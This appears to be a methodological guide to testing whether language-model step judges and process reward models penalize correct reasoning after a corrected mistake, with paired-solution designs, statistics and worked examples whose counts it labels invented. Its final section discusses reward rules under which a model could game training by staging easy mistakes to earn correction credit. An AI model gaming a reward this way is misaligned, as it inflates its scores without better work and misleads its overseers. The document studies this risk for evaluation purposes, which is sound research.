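The tester can compare pairs of clean solutions to the same problem to see how much scores vary without any mistake. For example, if the scores in these pairs often differed by 0.10, the tester would need many pairs to tell whether an average gap of 0.05 between recovered and clean solutions was more than chance. Matching is therefore most useful for confirming that a result from edited pairs also holds for untouched solutions.

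### Restarting an agent from a saved state

An agent's mistake changes something outside the transcript, so writing one in by hand can introduce contradictions. If the agent books a flight for the wrong day, the confirmation, the account balance and the list of bookings must all reflect it. Running the versions with and without the mistake in the same environment avoids these contradictions.

1. Choose a task in an environment that can save and restore its state. Save the state just before an important action.
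2. Let the agent take the right action and finish the task. This run is the clean version.
3. Restore the saved state and make the agent take a wrong action. Then let it notice and undo the mistake, or supply those actions from a script.
4. Replay the later actions from the clean run.
5. Compare the final states, and keep the pair only if they match in everything that matters to the task.

Even if the airline cancels the wrong booking without charge, the customer's history may still show it, and the new booking may have a different number. The history entry is probably harmless. The booking number may appear in later steps, so the tester should make it the same in both transcripts.

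Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, built related pairs to test judges that read images as well as text. In simple grid worlds, a planning program first produces a successful run. The simulator then changes the environment slightly and repeats the same actions, which now end in failure. Automatic checks confirm that the actions are identical, that the original run succeeds and the altered one fails, and that both obey the simulated world's rules.

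A test of recovery should keep the environment the same and change the actions. In one run, the agent might pick up the wrong object, put it back, and take the right one. The outcome check must also change, because both runs now have to succeed. The other checks from Zhang and colleagues still apply, but actions need to be identical only before the mistake and after the correction.

If the tester lets the agent continue freely instead of replaying its actions, the runs can diverge. Jiang and colleagues measured something similar in written reasoning. They took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B, restored the model's state at points between 10% and 80% of the way through, and sampled 100 new continuations from each point. About 0.7% of the continuations from first solutions ended with a wrong answer, compared with about 18% of those from later alternative solutions. A run that begins correctly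 can still end with a wrong answer, so the tester has to verify the result of every run.

Some services can't be replayed because they can't return to an earlier state, and a simulated customer may respond differently after seeing a mistake. Replaying works best with local files, test databases and simulators. Building such an environment takes a lot of effort, but the tester can then use it to produce many pairs and check the final states automatically.

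### Checking the pairs

Whatever the method, people who did not build the pairs should check them before the judge scores anything.

1. **The mistake is really wrong.** Use a calculator, a prover or a second reader. Then continue from the mistake without correcting it, and confirm that the final result changes.
2. **The correction really repairs it.** The correction must withdraw the wrong result, state the right one, and cover any other result that relied on the mistake. In the cut pair, it has to withdraw both \$2.50 and \$14.50.
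3. **No later step depends on the mistake.** List the numbers, facts or files that each later step uses, and trace them to their source. Searching for the wrong value helps, but it will miss results calculated from that value.
4. **The aligned steps are identical.** Compare them with a program, including punctuation and line breaks. Remove step numbers from both versions, because an extra step turns "Step 3" into "Step 4". Matched solutions can't pass this check, so report their results separately.
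5. **The end result is verified.** Compare both answers with the answer key. For agents, compare the final states, including costs and side effects.
6. **Readers can't easily spot the edited version.** Mix the edited solutions with natural ones of the same kind, and ask readers which ones someone has edited.

For the last check, solutions with an inserted mistake belong among naturally corrected solutions, and solutions with a mistake cut out belong among naturally clean ones. If readers instead see the clean and recovered versions side by side, they will notice the mistake, but that does not show that it looks artificial. With equal numbers of edited and natural solutions, a reader who guesses will be right about half the time. Over 100 independent judgements, guessing would produce 60 or more right answers less than 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that readers can detect the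 editing.

The PIE-V ratings can't replace this check, because the raters weren't asked to find the edits. Loginova and Keller showed them the original procedure and an altered version with the mistakes and corrections marked. The raters gave the mistakes an average of 3.41 out of 5 for how natural they seemed.

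## Ruling out length, wording and a judge that notices nothing

Besides the mistake, the recovered version of the shopping problem has one more step than the clean one, 15 more words (counting each number and symbol as a word), and an expression of doubt ("Checking that again"). A judge might lower its scores for any of these additions. If the scores don't differ, the judge may be scoring the correction fairly, or it may have failed to detect the mistake. A tester needs more than two versions to tell these possibilities apart.

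### The added versions

Every version in the table begins with "The notebooks cost 3 × \$4 = \$12." All except the unrecovered version end with "The total is \$12 + \$3 = \$15" and "The change is \$20 − \$15 = \$5," so they differ only in the steps about the pens.

| Version | First step about the pens | Second step about the pens | What it adds to the clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$3. | | |
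| Padded | The customer is also buying two pens, and the price of each pen is \$1.50. | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$3. | Length |
| Checked | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$3. | Checking that again, 2 × \$1.50 is \$3, so the pens do indeed cost \$3. | Length and words of doubt |
| Detour | In cents, each pen would cost 150, but it is simpler to stay with dollars. | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$3. | Length and an abandoned approach |
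| Silently corrected | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$2.50. | For two pens at \$1.50, 2 × \$1.50 is \$3, so the pens cost \$3. | Length and a mistake, without an admission |
| Recovered | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$2.50. | Checking that again, 2 × \$1.50 is \$3, not \$2.50, so the pens cost \$3. | Length, words of doubt, a mistake and its admission |
| Unrecovered | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$2.50. | | A mistake that remains |

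The unrecovered version continues with a total of \$14.50 and change of \$5.50. The five longer versions all have the same number of steps and the same number of words. For a real test, it is better to match them in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads.

Padding should make the solution longer without making it more informative. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a judge's preference for a response into two parts. One reflects qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length, and the other reflects the amount of information, which does. An extra calculation could therefore earn a higher score for the information it adds, whereas repeating a price from the problem adds none. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a language model to add a few explanatory or transitional phrases that don't change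 the meaning. A paired test must keep such phrases out of the aligned steps.

Even neutral padding can change a score. In *BabelJudge*, a small Qwen model chose between a reference answer and a copy with sentences repeated at the end. It preferred the padded copy in 7.5% of its judgements in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. With only ten reference answers and 40 judgements per language, that is 3 judgements in English and 10 in Hindi. *BabelJudge* also defines a version for agents, which repeats steps at the end of a run and counts how often the judge prefers the longer run, but reports no results for it.

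A tester who borrows the idea should put the padding where the correction appears in the recovered version. A left-to-right judge scores the aligned steps before it reaches padding at the end, so padding there cannot affect their scores.

The direction of the effect also varies. Restatements often raised the scores given by the Qwen PRM that Shihab and colleagues tested, but *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini accepted late and long steps less often than it should have. The shortfall was largest, at 43.9 percentage points, for restatements in the last fifth of a solution. A tester therefore has to measure the correction for length for each judge rather than take it from another study.

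The checked version tests whether the judge reacts to words of doubt when nothing is wrong. This is plausible because Shihab and colleagues found that changing how confident a solution sounds distorted the relation between scores and correctness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning can change a judge's verdict even when the actions and observations stay the same.

The detour version tests whether judges penalize exploration. On agent tasks, they may even reward it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that judges often penalized efficient, direct answers and rewarded unnecessary tool calls. A judge may reasonably label the detour neutral, but the total and the change should score the same as in the padded version.

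The silently corrected version is the hardest to interpret. It gives two prices for the pens without indicating which is right, so the judge may score the next step low because of the contradiction. This version is best used only to test whether announcing a correction raises or lowers the later scores.

### Splitting the gap

Let s(v) be the average score of the total and the change in version v. The carry-over penalty is then the sum of three differences:

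s(clean) − s(recovered) = [s(clean) − s(padded)] + [s(padded) − s(checked)] + [s(checked) − s(recovered)].

The differences on the right measure the effects of length, of words of doubt, and of the mistake together with its admission. Suppose a judge's average scores are 0.95 for the clean version, 0.93 for the padded one, 0.86 for the checked one and 0.75 for the recovered one. The penalty is 0.20, of which 0.02 comes from length, 0.07 from words of doubt and 0.11 from the mistake and its admission. A tester who had only the clean and recovered versions would attribute the whole 0.20 to the mistake.

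The 0.07 is still a fault in the judge, because it marks down sound steps after a harmless check. But the same fault would affect any solver that double-checks, including one that never makes a mistake, so training the judge on more corrected mistakes may not remove it.

If the silently corrected version scores 0.80, announcing the correction lowers the score by a further 0.05. If it scores 0.70, announcing the correction raises the score by 0.05, even though the recovered version still scores below the clean one.

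This division works best when the effects add up, which they may not. *LUCID* found that the biases for step type and position were not additive. Likewise, a judge might ignore "Checking that again" after a correct step but react strongly to it after a wrong one. The last difference would then include part of the reaction to the wording.

### Whether the judge notices the mistake

A judge that never flags anything gives the clean and recovered versions the same verdict, so it would pass a test for unfair penalties. Testing the unrecovered version can expose this, but only if the tester also checks how often the judge flags clean work. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* uses a measure that includes both, called paired discrimination (Δ), which is the flag rate on faulty copies minus the flag rate on the clean runs they were made from.

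In four of the study's six fault types, the customer-support agent's final reply is identical to the one in the clean run. One judge, based on Qwen2.5 14B, received only the customer's request and this reply, so it could not see the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type. But it flagged the clean originals just as often, so Δ was 0 for all four types.

The detection rates were high because of the kinds of case in which the faults occurred. The judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly referred the case to a person because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The two fault types the judge appeared to detect best could occur only in cases where a refund was due. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October 2026 with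 the same prompts but newer software for running the model, the apparent detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still 0.

The same model did far better when it received every step and instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the 100 clean runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. The instructions mattered as well as the extra information, since Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply.

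The step-checking judge detected some faults well but missed others. In another fault type, the agent added an invented promise to its reply. The judge caught the promise of a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. These rates come from scripted faults in a single environment and won't carry over to other settings. A tester should check detection separately for each kind of mistake and use several wordings for the correction.

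A tester can subtract a judge's rejection rate for clean versions from its rate for unrecovered versions to get detection, and from its rate for recovered versions to get the penalty. The table shows both, in percentage points, for five invented judges that give a verdict on the whole solution.

| Judge | Clean rejected | Recovered rejected | Unrecovered rejected | Detection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
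| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Checks only the final answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Notices mistakes and accepts corrections | 5% | 8% | 90% | 85 | 3 |
| Notices mistakes but ignores corrections | 5% | 60% | 90% | 85 | 55 |

The judge that checks only the final answer has the best figures in the table. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists ignoring the steps among the known biases of language-model judges, under the name "fallacy oversight". The unrecovered version can't reveal this bias, because its final answer is wrong as well as its reasoning.

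The tester therefore also needs the score for the mistaken step itself. Judges A and B from the earlier example give the correct pen price 0.95 and the false one 0.10, so both detect the mistake. A judge that checks only the final answer would score the two prices about the same. If a judge gives only an overall verdict, the tester can ask it in a separate run to list any false statements in the recovered version.

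The carry-over penalty should be reported separately for pairs where the judge noticed the mistake. Otherwise, a judge that misses most mistakes will have a low average penalty, even if the penalty is large whenever it notices one.

Some judges reward even futile retries, so tests with agents may need one more version, in which the correction fails. In the shopping problem, this could read "Checking that again, 2 × \$1.50 is \$2.50, so the pens do indeed cost \$2.50." A judge that scores this failed check as highly as a successful one is responding to the appearance of a correction, so its high scores for recovered solutions are weak evidence that it recognizes real corrections.

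### What to vary and record

The table suggests a basic setting for each factor that may affect the result, and a variation to try once the basic test works.

| Factor | Basic setting | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the mistake | Middle of the solution | First or last quarter |
| Severity | Moderate: the pens cost \$2.50 | Small or large: \$2.90 or \$30 |
| Distance to the correction | Next step | Three or more steps later |
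| Number of mistakes | One | Two or three, each corrected |
| Side effects | None | A known cost or a lasting record |
| What the judge sees | The same as in its intended use | With and without the final result or a reference answer |

The mistake's position is best recorded as its step number divided by the total number of steps. Judges could be either harsher or more lenient on later steps. GPT-5-mini was too harsh on late steps in *LUCID*, whereas judges in *Aligning Agents via Planning* often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long series of harmless turns. An extra step also pushes back every step after it, so the padded version needs its extra step in the same place as the recovered version. Very late mistakes are of limited use because they leave few aligned steps to compare.

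Severity affects both how easily a judge notices a mistake and how much it deducts. Sometimes the deduction comes from the judge's instructions. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a judge prompt with a major penalty for fatal errors, a moderate one for significant errors, and a minor one for "Minor/Recoverable Issues". With that prompt, a judge that gave the whole recovered trajectory a slightly lower score would be following its instructions, so the tester should save the full prompt with the results.

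Sorting the mistakes by the size of the numerical error, or by the damage an agent's action caused, is better than using the judge's own severity ratings because it gives the same groups for every judge. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 coding sessions with inserted failures on a scale from 1 to 10, and some were systematically harsher than others.

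Increasing the distance between a mistake and its correction can also increase the number of wrong steps. If the solver calculates a total of \$14.50 before correcting the pen price, the correction comes later, but the solution also contains two wrong results instead of one. To change only the distance, the solver can price the pens, then the notebooks, and then correct the pen price. The notebooks step doesn't depend on the mistake, so the solution still contains only one wrong step.

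More mistakes also change the gap a perfect judge would show. Suppose the solver gets the prices of both the notebooks and the pens wrong and corrects each in the next step. Two of the six steps are then wrong, so the justified difference in the mean rises from 0.20 to 0.33 under rules where an error stops counting once it is corrected. The total and the change are still correct, so the acceptable carry-over penalty for a judge of step soundness stays close to zero.

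Pairs with side effects need their own group, because mixing them with harmless mistakes would make the average penalty hard to interpret.

A judge that sees the final result may excuse an earlier mistake because the answer came out right. A reference answer makes this easier, because the judge can confirm that \$5 is correct without following the steps. Reference answers can also worsen judgement. *AgentJudgeBench*, a test of judges for tool-using agents, found that they lowered alignment by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, possibly because the models relied on them too heavily. The tester should use separate runs to vary what the judge sees and what it has to do, since both affected the results in *trajectory-judge*.

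Testers should also record which model wrote each solution and each correction. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating judges of agents, checks whether judges criticize agents from their own model family less often than they criticize other agents. If a model from the judge's family wrote the clean solution and a model from another family wrote the correction, the judge's preference for its own family could look like a penalty for recovering from an error.

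### A minimum set for a small budget

Four versions are enough for a first test: clean, checked, recovered and unrecovered. The checked version is as long as the recovered one and also contains words of doubt, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the mistake and its admission reasonably well. The unrecovered version, together with the score for the mistaken step, shows whether the judge notices the mistake.

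In the shopping problem, these four versions have 18 steps in total, compared with 33 for all seven. A judge that scores one step per call would need 1,800 calls for 100 problems of this length, instead of 3,300. The money saved is better spent on more problems than on more versions, with all factors at their basic setting and at least three or four wordings for the correction.

The results then determine which versions to add:

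- If the checked version scores lower than the clean one, add the padded version to find out whether length or wording is responsible.
- If the recovered version scores lower than the checked one, add the silently corrected version to see whether the admission contributes.
- If solvers in the intended use often try and abandon approaches, add the detour.
- If the judge doesn't notice the mistake, try more obvious mistakes or a different prompt before adding any versions.

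Equal scores for the clean and checked versions don't prove that length and wording have no effect, because extra length might raise a score by as much as words of doubt lower it. Even then, comparing the checked and recovered versions is still useful, because both contain the extra length and the doubt.

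## Running the judge, analysing the pairs and tracing a gap

After checking the pairs, the tester can run the judge, compare how often it accepts each version, and look for the cause of any gap. The procedure below is a proposal, and the counts in its worked example are invented.

### Running the judge

1. Record the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the aggregation rule and the score a solution needs to pass. If any of these needs tuning, tune it on a separate batch of pairs and leave that batch out of the results.
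2. Score each version in its own call, without showing the judge the others. Mix the versions in random order, so that a change to the service midway affects them all equally.
3. If the judge's output varies, call it several times per version, with the same number of calls for each.
4. Save every step score and reply, and count unreadable replies separately for each version. If longer solutions produce more of them and the tester counts them as rejections, they will look like a penalty.

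The pass mark can create or hide a gap. If a clean solution scores 0.62 and its recovered version 0.55, only the clean one passes at a mark of 0.6, but both pass at 0.5. The tester should therefore report the average scores as well as the verdicts.

Testers should normally average repeated calls, and use a majority vote only if the real system does, because a majority vote exaggerates small leanings. Suppose a judge accepts a clean solution on 60% of calls and its recovered version on 40%. The gap is 20 points, but a majority vote over many calls would almost always accept the first and reject the second. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, saw a similar effect when they tested how well language models defend correct answers against a counter-argument. Their untrained models gave in too easily, and taking the majority of 64 samples made them keep correct answers even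 less often.

Some systems show the judge two solutions side by side and ask which is better. The tester then has to run each pair in both orders. If the judge prefers the clean version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average preference is 70%, and position accounts for the 20-point difference. A 70% preference still doesn't prove the judge is unfair, because a judge forced to choose between two correct solutions may reasonably pick the one without a false statement. Scoring each solution separately avoids this forced choice.

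If a prompted judge is meant to score each step using only the steps so far, the tester has to cut the transcript after the step under review, because an instruction to ignore later steps does not hide them. If scores for the steps before the mistake differ more between the clean and recovered versions than between repeated calls, something has gone wrong in the run, such as a later step leaking into the prompt.

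### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a prompted judge scores every step, and a solution passes if its mean score is at least 0.7. Judge A, which marks down only the false pen price, gives the recovered shopping solution a mean of 0.77, so the false step alone doesn't make it fail. Assume the same is true of all 200 problems in the test, with one pair per problem. A fair judge would then accept both versions every time. The actual judge gives these verdicts:

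| | Recovered accepted | Recovered rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accepted | 150 | 34 | 184 |
| Clean rejected | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

It accepts 92% of the clean versions and 78% of the recovered ones, a gap of 14 points. The 160 pairs with matching verdicts contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the other 40. Let b be the number of pairs in which the judge accepts only the clean version, c the number in which it accepts only the recovered one, and n the number of all pairs. The gap and its 95% interval are

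(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 34, c = 6 and n = 200, this gives 14 points with an interval of about 8 to 20.

McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain such a lopsided split. If the judge had no tendency either way, each of the 40 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 28² / 40 = 19.6.

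A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 19.6 or higher about once in 100,000. When the verdicts differ in fewer than about 25 pairs, the tester should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

The 14 points include any reaction to the extra text. Suppose the judge accepts 88% of the checked versions, in which the solver double-checks a correct step. Then 4 points go with the checking text, and 10 remain for the mistake and its admission. Each part needs its own interval, which depends on how the verdicts pair up:

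| Comparison | Only the first accepted | Only the second accepted | Gap | 95% interval | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and checked | 13 | 5 | 4 points | 0 to 8 | 3.6 |
| Checked and recovered | 28 | 8 | 10 points | 4 to 16 | 11.1 |

In this case the 10 points are clearly more than chance, while the 4 points could be noise.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If a tester makes four pairs from each of 50 problems, a judge that has trouble with one problem may misjudge all four pairs made from it, so the 200 pairs contain less information than 200 independent pairs would. The tester can account for this by resampling problems instead of individual pairs. In each round, the tester draws 50 problems at random from the 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs from each drawn problem, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95%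 of the results form the interval. If verdict differences within a problem had a correlation of 0.3, the interval in the example would widen from about 8–20 points to about 6–22.

The same method works for repeated calls and for average step scores, including the carry-over penalty. McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to averages over several calls, because it needs one verdict per version. Abbasloo and Cheng had eight samples for each of 327 questions, but grouped them by question when calculating intervals because repeats of a question aren't independent.

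### How many pairs, and when there is no penalty

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the tester wants to detect, d, and on the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ, p. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual 5% test, the tester needs about

n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²)]² / d².

If the verdicts differ in 15% of pairs and the gap is 5 points, n is about 470. The table gives n for other cases, rounded up to the next ten.

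| Gap to detect | Verdicts differ in 10% of pairs | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,310 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 320 | 470 | 630 |
| 10 points | 80 | 120 | 160 |

A pilot run with 50 pairs gives a rough estimate of p. The numbers are for independent pairs, so a tester who makes several pairs per problem needs more pairs.

A judge may be biased even if the test finds no statistically significant difference. Suppose that in 200 pairs the judge accepts only the clean version 12 times and only the recovered version 8 times. McNemar's statistic is 0.8, which is not significant, but the confidence interval for the penalty runs from −2 to 6 points, so a penalty of 6 points remains possible. To claim that there is no meaningful bias, the tester has to set a margin before the run and show that the whole interval lies inside it. If the margin is 5 points, these 200 pairs are not enough,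 but 800 pairs with the same proportions would give an interval of about 0 to 4 points, which would support the claim.

Abbasloo and Cheng followed this practice. Before running most of their comparisons, they set a margin of 5 points for how much accuracy a model could lose under challenge, and committed to reporting the result either way. The model they had trained passed with an interval of −1.5 to +6.1 points for the change in accuracy, because only a loss counted against it. The untrained model failed, with an interval of −28.8 to −13.5. Someone testing a step judge can likewise check one end of the gap's interval or both. The upper end has to stay below the margin to support a claim that recovered solutions suffer no penalty, and both ends have to stay inside it to support a claim that the judge treats both versions alike.

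Ruling out a penalty can take more pairs than finding one. If the verdicts differ in 15% of pairs and the true gap is zero, about 470 pairs give an 80% chance of showing that the penalty is below 5 points. If the true gap is 2 points, that takes about 1,300 pairs.

### Whether a penalty changes which answer wins

A gap in scores does practical harm when the judge scores a recovered correct solution below a wrong one. To measure this, the tester adds to each problem a fluent wrong solution with no visible doubt or corrections, preferably written by the model whose solutions the judge will rank. The tester then counts how often the wrong solution outscores the recovered version and how often it outscores the clean one, with ties counted as half.

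For example, a wrong solution to the shopping problem might correctly reach the total of \$15 but then give the change as \$6. Suppose judge A only partly penalizes the error and scores the steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40.

| Aggregation | Clean, \$5 change | Recovered, \$5 change | Fluent, \$6 change | Does the recovered version win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | No |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | No |
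| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Yes |

Judge A has no carry-over penalty, but it would still choose the wrong change over the recovered solution if its step scores were combined by taking the minimum or the mean. The ranking test therefore detects harm that the carry-over penalty does not measure.

Comparing the fluent wrong solution with the clean version shows how much of the harm comes from the mistake and its correction. If the wrong solution beats the clean version in 16 of 200 problems and beats the recovered version in 50, the judge ranks wrong answers too high in 8% of cases even when the correct solution is clean. The mistake and its correction raise that rate by 17 percentage points, to 25%. McNemar's test applies here as well.

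In best-of-N selection, the damage is usually smaller, because the selected answer is still right if a clean correct solution ranks first. To measure the damage, the tester can replace some of the clean correct solutions among each problem's N with their recovered versions and check how often the selected answer changes from right to wrong. The share replaced should match how often corrected mistakes occur in practice.

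Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared ten PRMs that chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems ranged only from 71.5% to 76.1%, and a majority vote reached 75.8%. A penalty that lowered accuracy by two points would erase much of the difference between a good judge and a mediocre one.

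### Tracing the gap

If the test finds a gap, the tester can look for its cause by changing one setting at a time and rerunning the same pairs. The next table continues the invented example, with only one setting changed in each row.

| Change | Clean accepted | Checked accepted | Recovered accepted | Gap for the text | Gap for the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 78% | 4 | 10 |
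| Last score instead of the mean | 93% | 90% | 83% | 3 | 7 |
| Instruction that a correction ends the error | 92% | 88% | 85% | 4 | 3 |
| Final answer hidden | 90% | 86% | 75% | 4 | 11 |
| Instruction against expressing doubt removed | 92% | 91% | 81% | 1 | 10 |

Here, clarifying the labelling instruction has the largest effect, removing most of the gap for the mistake. The judge was apparently still counting the error after it had been corrected. Hiding the final answer changes the gaps little, so the judge was not relying on it much. Removing the instruction against doubt affects only the gap for the text.

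With 200 pairs, changes of two or three points may be noise. The tester should subtract the new gap from the old one for each pair, then resample problems to calculate a confidence interval for the average change. The effects of two settings may overlap, so changing both may not produce the sum of their separate improvements. The tester should confirm the chosen combination on new pairs, because someone who tries many settings on the same pairs is likely to find one that appears to work only by luck.

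**Aggregation** is the easiest setting to test, because the tester can recalculate results from the saved step scores without rerunning the judge. It also varies more than users may realise. The comparison of ten PRMs used the mean for eight, the minimum for one and the sum for another. Summing can favour a recovered solution, because its extra step adds to the total. Judge A's scores add up to 3.80 for the clean shopping solution and 3.85 for the recovered one.

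Training rules can also turn step scores into a penalty. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), a solution with a correct answer earns a reward of 1, but loses a fixed amount if the PRM's score falls by too large a share of its previous value from one step to the next. For the recovered shopping solution, the scores from judge A and judge B both fall by (0.95 − 0.10)/0.95, or 89%, so both would trigger the same deduction. Removing judge B's carry-over penalty would not help the solver. The rule sensibly aims to discourage right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and models trained with it did better than models trained on final answers alone. But it treats a mistake that the solver corrected like one that happened not to affect the answer.

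**Prompt wording.** The same paper's "Double Checking" prompt could cause a penalty if someone used it in a judge. It requires a solution to be "free of any elements of doubt or speculative reasoning" and lists phrases to avoid, such as "let us assume". The researchers used it to filter whole solutions for training data, not to score steps. Filtering out doubt makes sense there because they had given a language model the right answers and asked it to write solutions, and phrases such as "we must trust the answer" revealed that it could not solve the problem.

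The same instruction could make a step judge give low scores to "Checking that again" even when the check is correct. To find out, a tester can run the judge on the clean, checked and recovered versions with and without the instruction. If the instruction is the cause, removing it should raise the checked version's score, as in the last row of the table.

If hiding the final answer increases the penalty, the judge was relying on the correct answer when it scored the corrected mistake. This would matter in a search, where the judge has to score unfinished solutions. The tester should remove the answer from every version, along with any sentence that restates it.

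The tester can change the **labelling instruction** for a prompted judge by editing the prompt. With a trained PRM, the tester would have to relabel the training data and retrain the model, so they should try the other settings first.

### Labels for steps that are corrected later

Some labelling methods deliberately mark a step as wrong even if it is corrected later. The label concerns the mistake itself, though it can look like a penalty on recovery. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses one such method, reflection-aware label correction, which is meant to repair labels from the completion method. Those labels can mark a false step as good because the model that finishes the solution corrects the mistake.

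The correction works as follows:

1. A model writes eight continuations from the step.
2. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, a second model checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step in question.
3. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step, even though its answer is right.
4. The step gets a good label only if at least one successful continuation remains.

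Suppose five of eight continuations from "the pens cost \$2.50" end with the correct change, all after fixing the price. The old method labels the step good, but the new one labels it wrong. Continuations from a step after the correction, "the total is \$15", reach \$5 without revising the total, so the new method still labels that step good. The prompt also includes the rule that corrections unrelated to the current step do not make it wrong. A "once wrong, always wrong" rule would instead mark the total as wrong too.

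The labelling model reads the later steps, while the PRM trained on its labels sees only the steps so far. The PRM therefore has to recognise "the pens cost \$2.50" as false before the correction appears, which is a reasonable demand for simple arithmetic.

The new labels matched human labels more closely. For solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A PRM trained on the corrected labels reached an average F1 of 44.3% on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4% for one trained on the original labels. The average rose to 57.4% after a further stage in which the PRM revised labels that differed strongly from its predictions.

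None of these results shows how the PRM scores sound steps after a correction, because ProcessBench stops at the first error. In one published example, the PRM gives low scores to everything after the false claim that 481 is prime, but that solution never corrects the claim, and its later steps rely on it. The three PRMs would still be useful for tracing a gap. They share a base model and a set of problems, so a paired test on the first two would show fairly directly whether the new labels affect carry-over.

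*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* shows how labels on the steps after an error can affect training. Its researchers created about 302,000 solutions with an inserted misreading of an image and labelled every later step as wrong. When they used the PRM's scores directly as rewards, the model wrote shorter solutions with fewer steps, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained on final answers alone. They think the training labels made the PRM score late steps too conservatively. That explanation fits both a carry-over penalty and a general tendency to score late steps low, and only a comparison with error-free solutions of the same length could separate the two.

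### Checking a repair

A developer can shrink the gap by making the judge more lenient overall, so the tester has to rerun the unrecovered versions after any fix to the judge. In the next example, a new prompt almost removes the gap but also makes the judge miss more real errors.

| | Clean accepted | Recovered accepted | Unrecovered accepted | Gap | Average of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
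| Before the repair | 92% | 78% | 12% | 14 | 83% |
| After the repair | 94% | 91% | 30% | 3 | 80.5% |

The last column averages the share of recovered versions the judge accepts and the share of unrecovered versions it rejects. It fell from (78 + 88)/2 to (91 + 70)/2, so the repaired judge is slightly worse at telling corrected mistakes from uncorrected ones. A good repair raises this average rather than reducing one kind of error while increasing the other.

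Abbasloo and Cheng used the same kind of average to test whether their models judged counter-arguments better. They compared a model rewarded for its verdict on the counter-argument with one that only had to give a verdict. The rewarded model kept its right answers 6.2 points more often, but also accepted valid objections 7.6 points less often. The average barely changed, so on that test the extra reward had made the model less likely to change its answer but no better at telling valid objections from invalid ones.

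The rerun should include new problems and new wordings for the correction, because a prompt written around "Checking that again" may work only for that phrase. If the judge scores agents, the tester should also repeat the version where the correction fails.

### Rewarding staged mistakes

If the judge gives credit for corrections, a model trained on its scores might learn to make easy mistakes and fix them instead of getting the step right the first time. No published study appears to have looked for this behaviour under rewards from a step judge, so the risk is a conjecture. The incentive exists only if the version with the corrected mistake scores higher overall than the clean one, which can be checked by comparing their total rewards.

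The table applies several reward rules. The first three rows use the shopping problem, where r is the size of the reward for one stretch of reasoning. The last two rows compare a model that answers correctly twice with one that answers incorrectly, then correctly.

| Reward rule | Without a mistake | With a staged mistake | Does staging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of judge A's scores | 3.80 | 3.85 | Yes, slightly |
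| Mean of judge A's scores | 0.95 | 0.77 | No |
| *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* | r | r − r + r = r | No |
| Self-correction bonus with α = 10 | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | 2.4 | At most 2.4 | No |

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* avoids the problem by merging neighbouring steps. It counts the solver's reflections as correct so that training does not suppress self-correction, but it gives only one reward for each unbroken stretch of correct steps. If it rewarded every step separately, a correction spread over three steps would add 3r, while the mistake would subtract only r.

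The bonus in the fourth row comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right, and 0 otherwise. The model earns

r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁),

so for any α above 1, being wrong and then right pays more than being right twice. The purpose was to stop the model from settling into a habit of never changing its answer. Despite the incentive, there was no clear sign of staging. On competition mathematics, 60.0% of first answers were right both with and without the bonus, compared with 52.6% before training. Training also included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which may have limited any exploitation.

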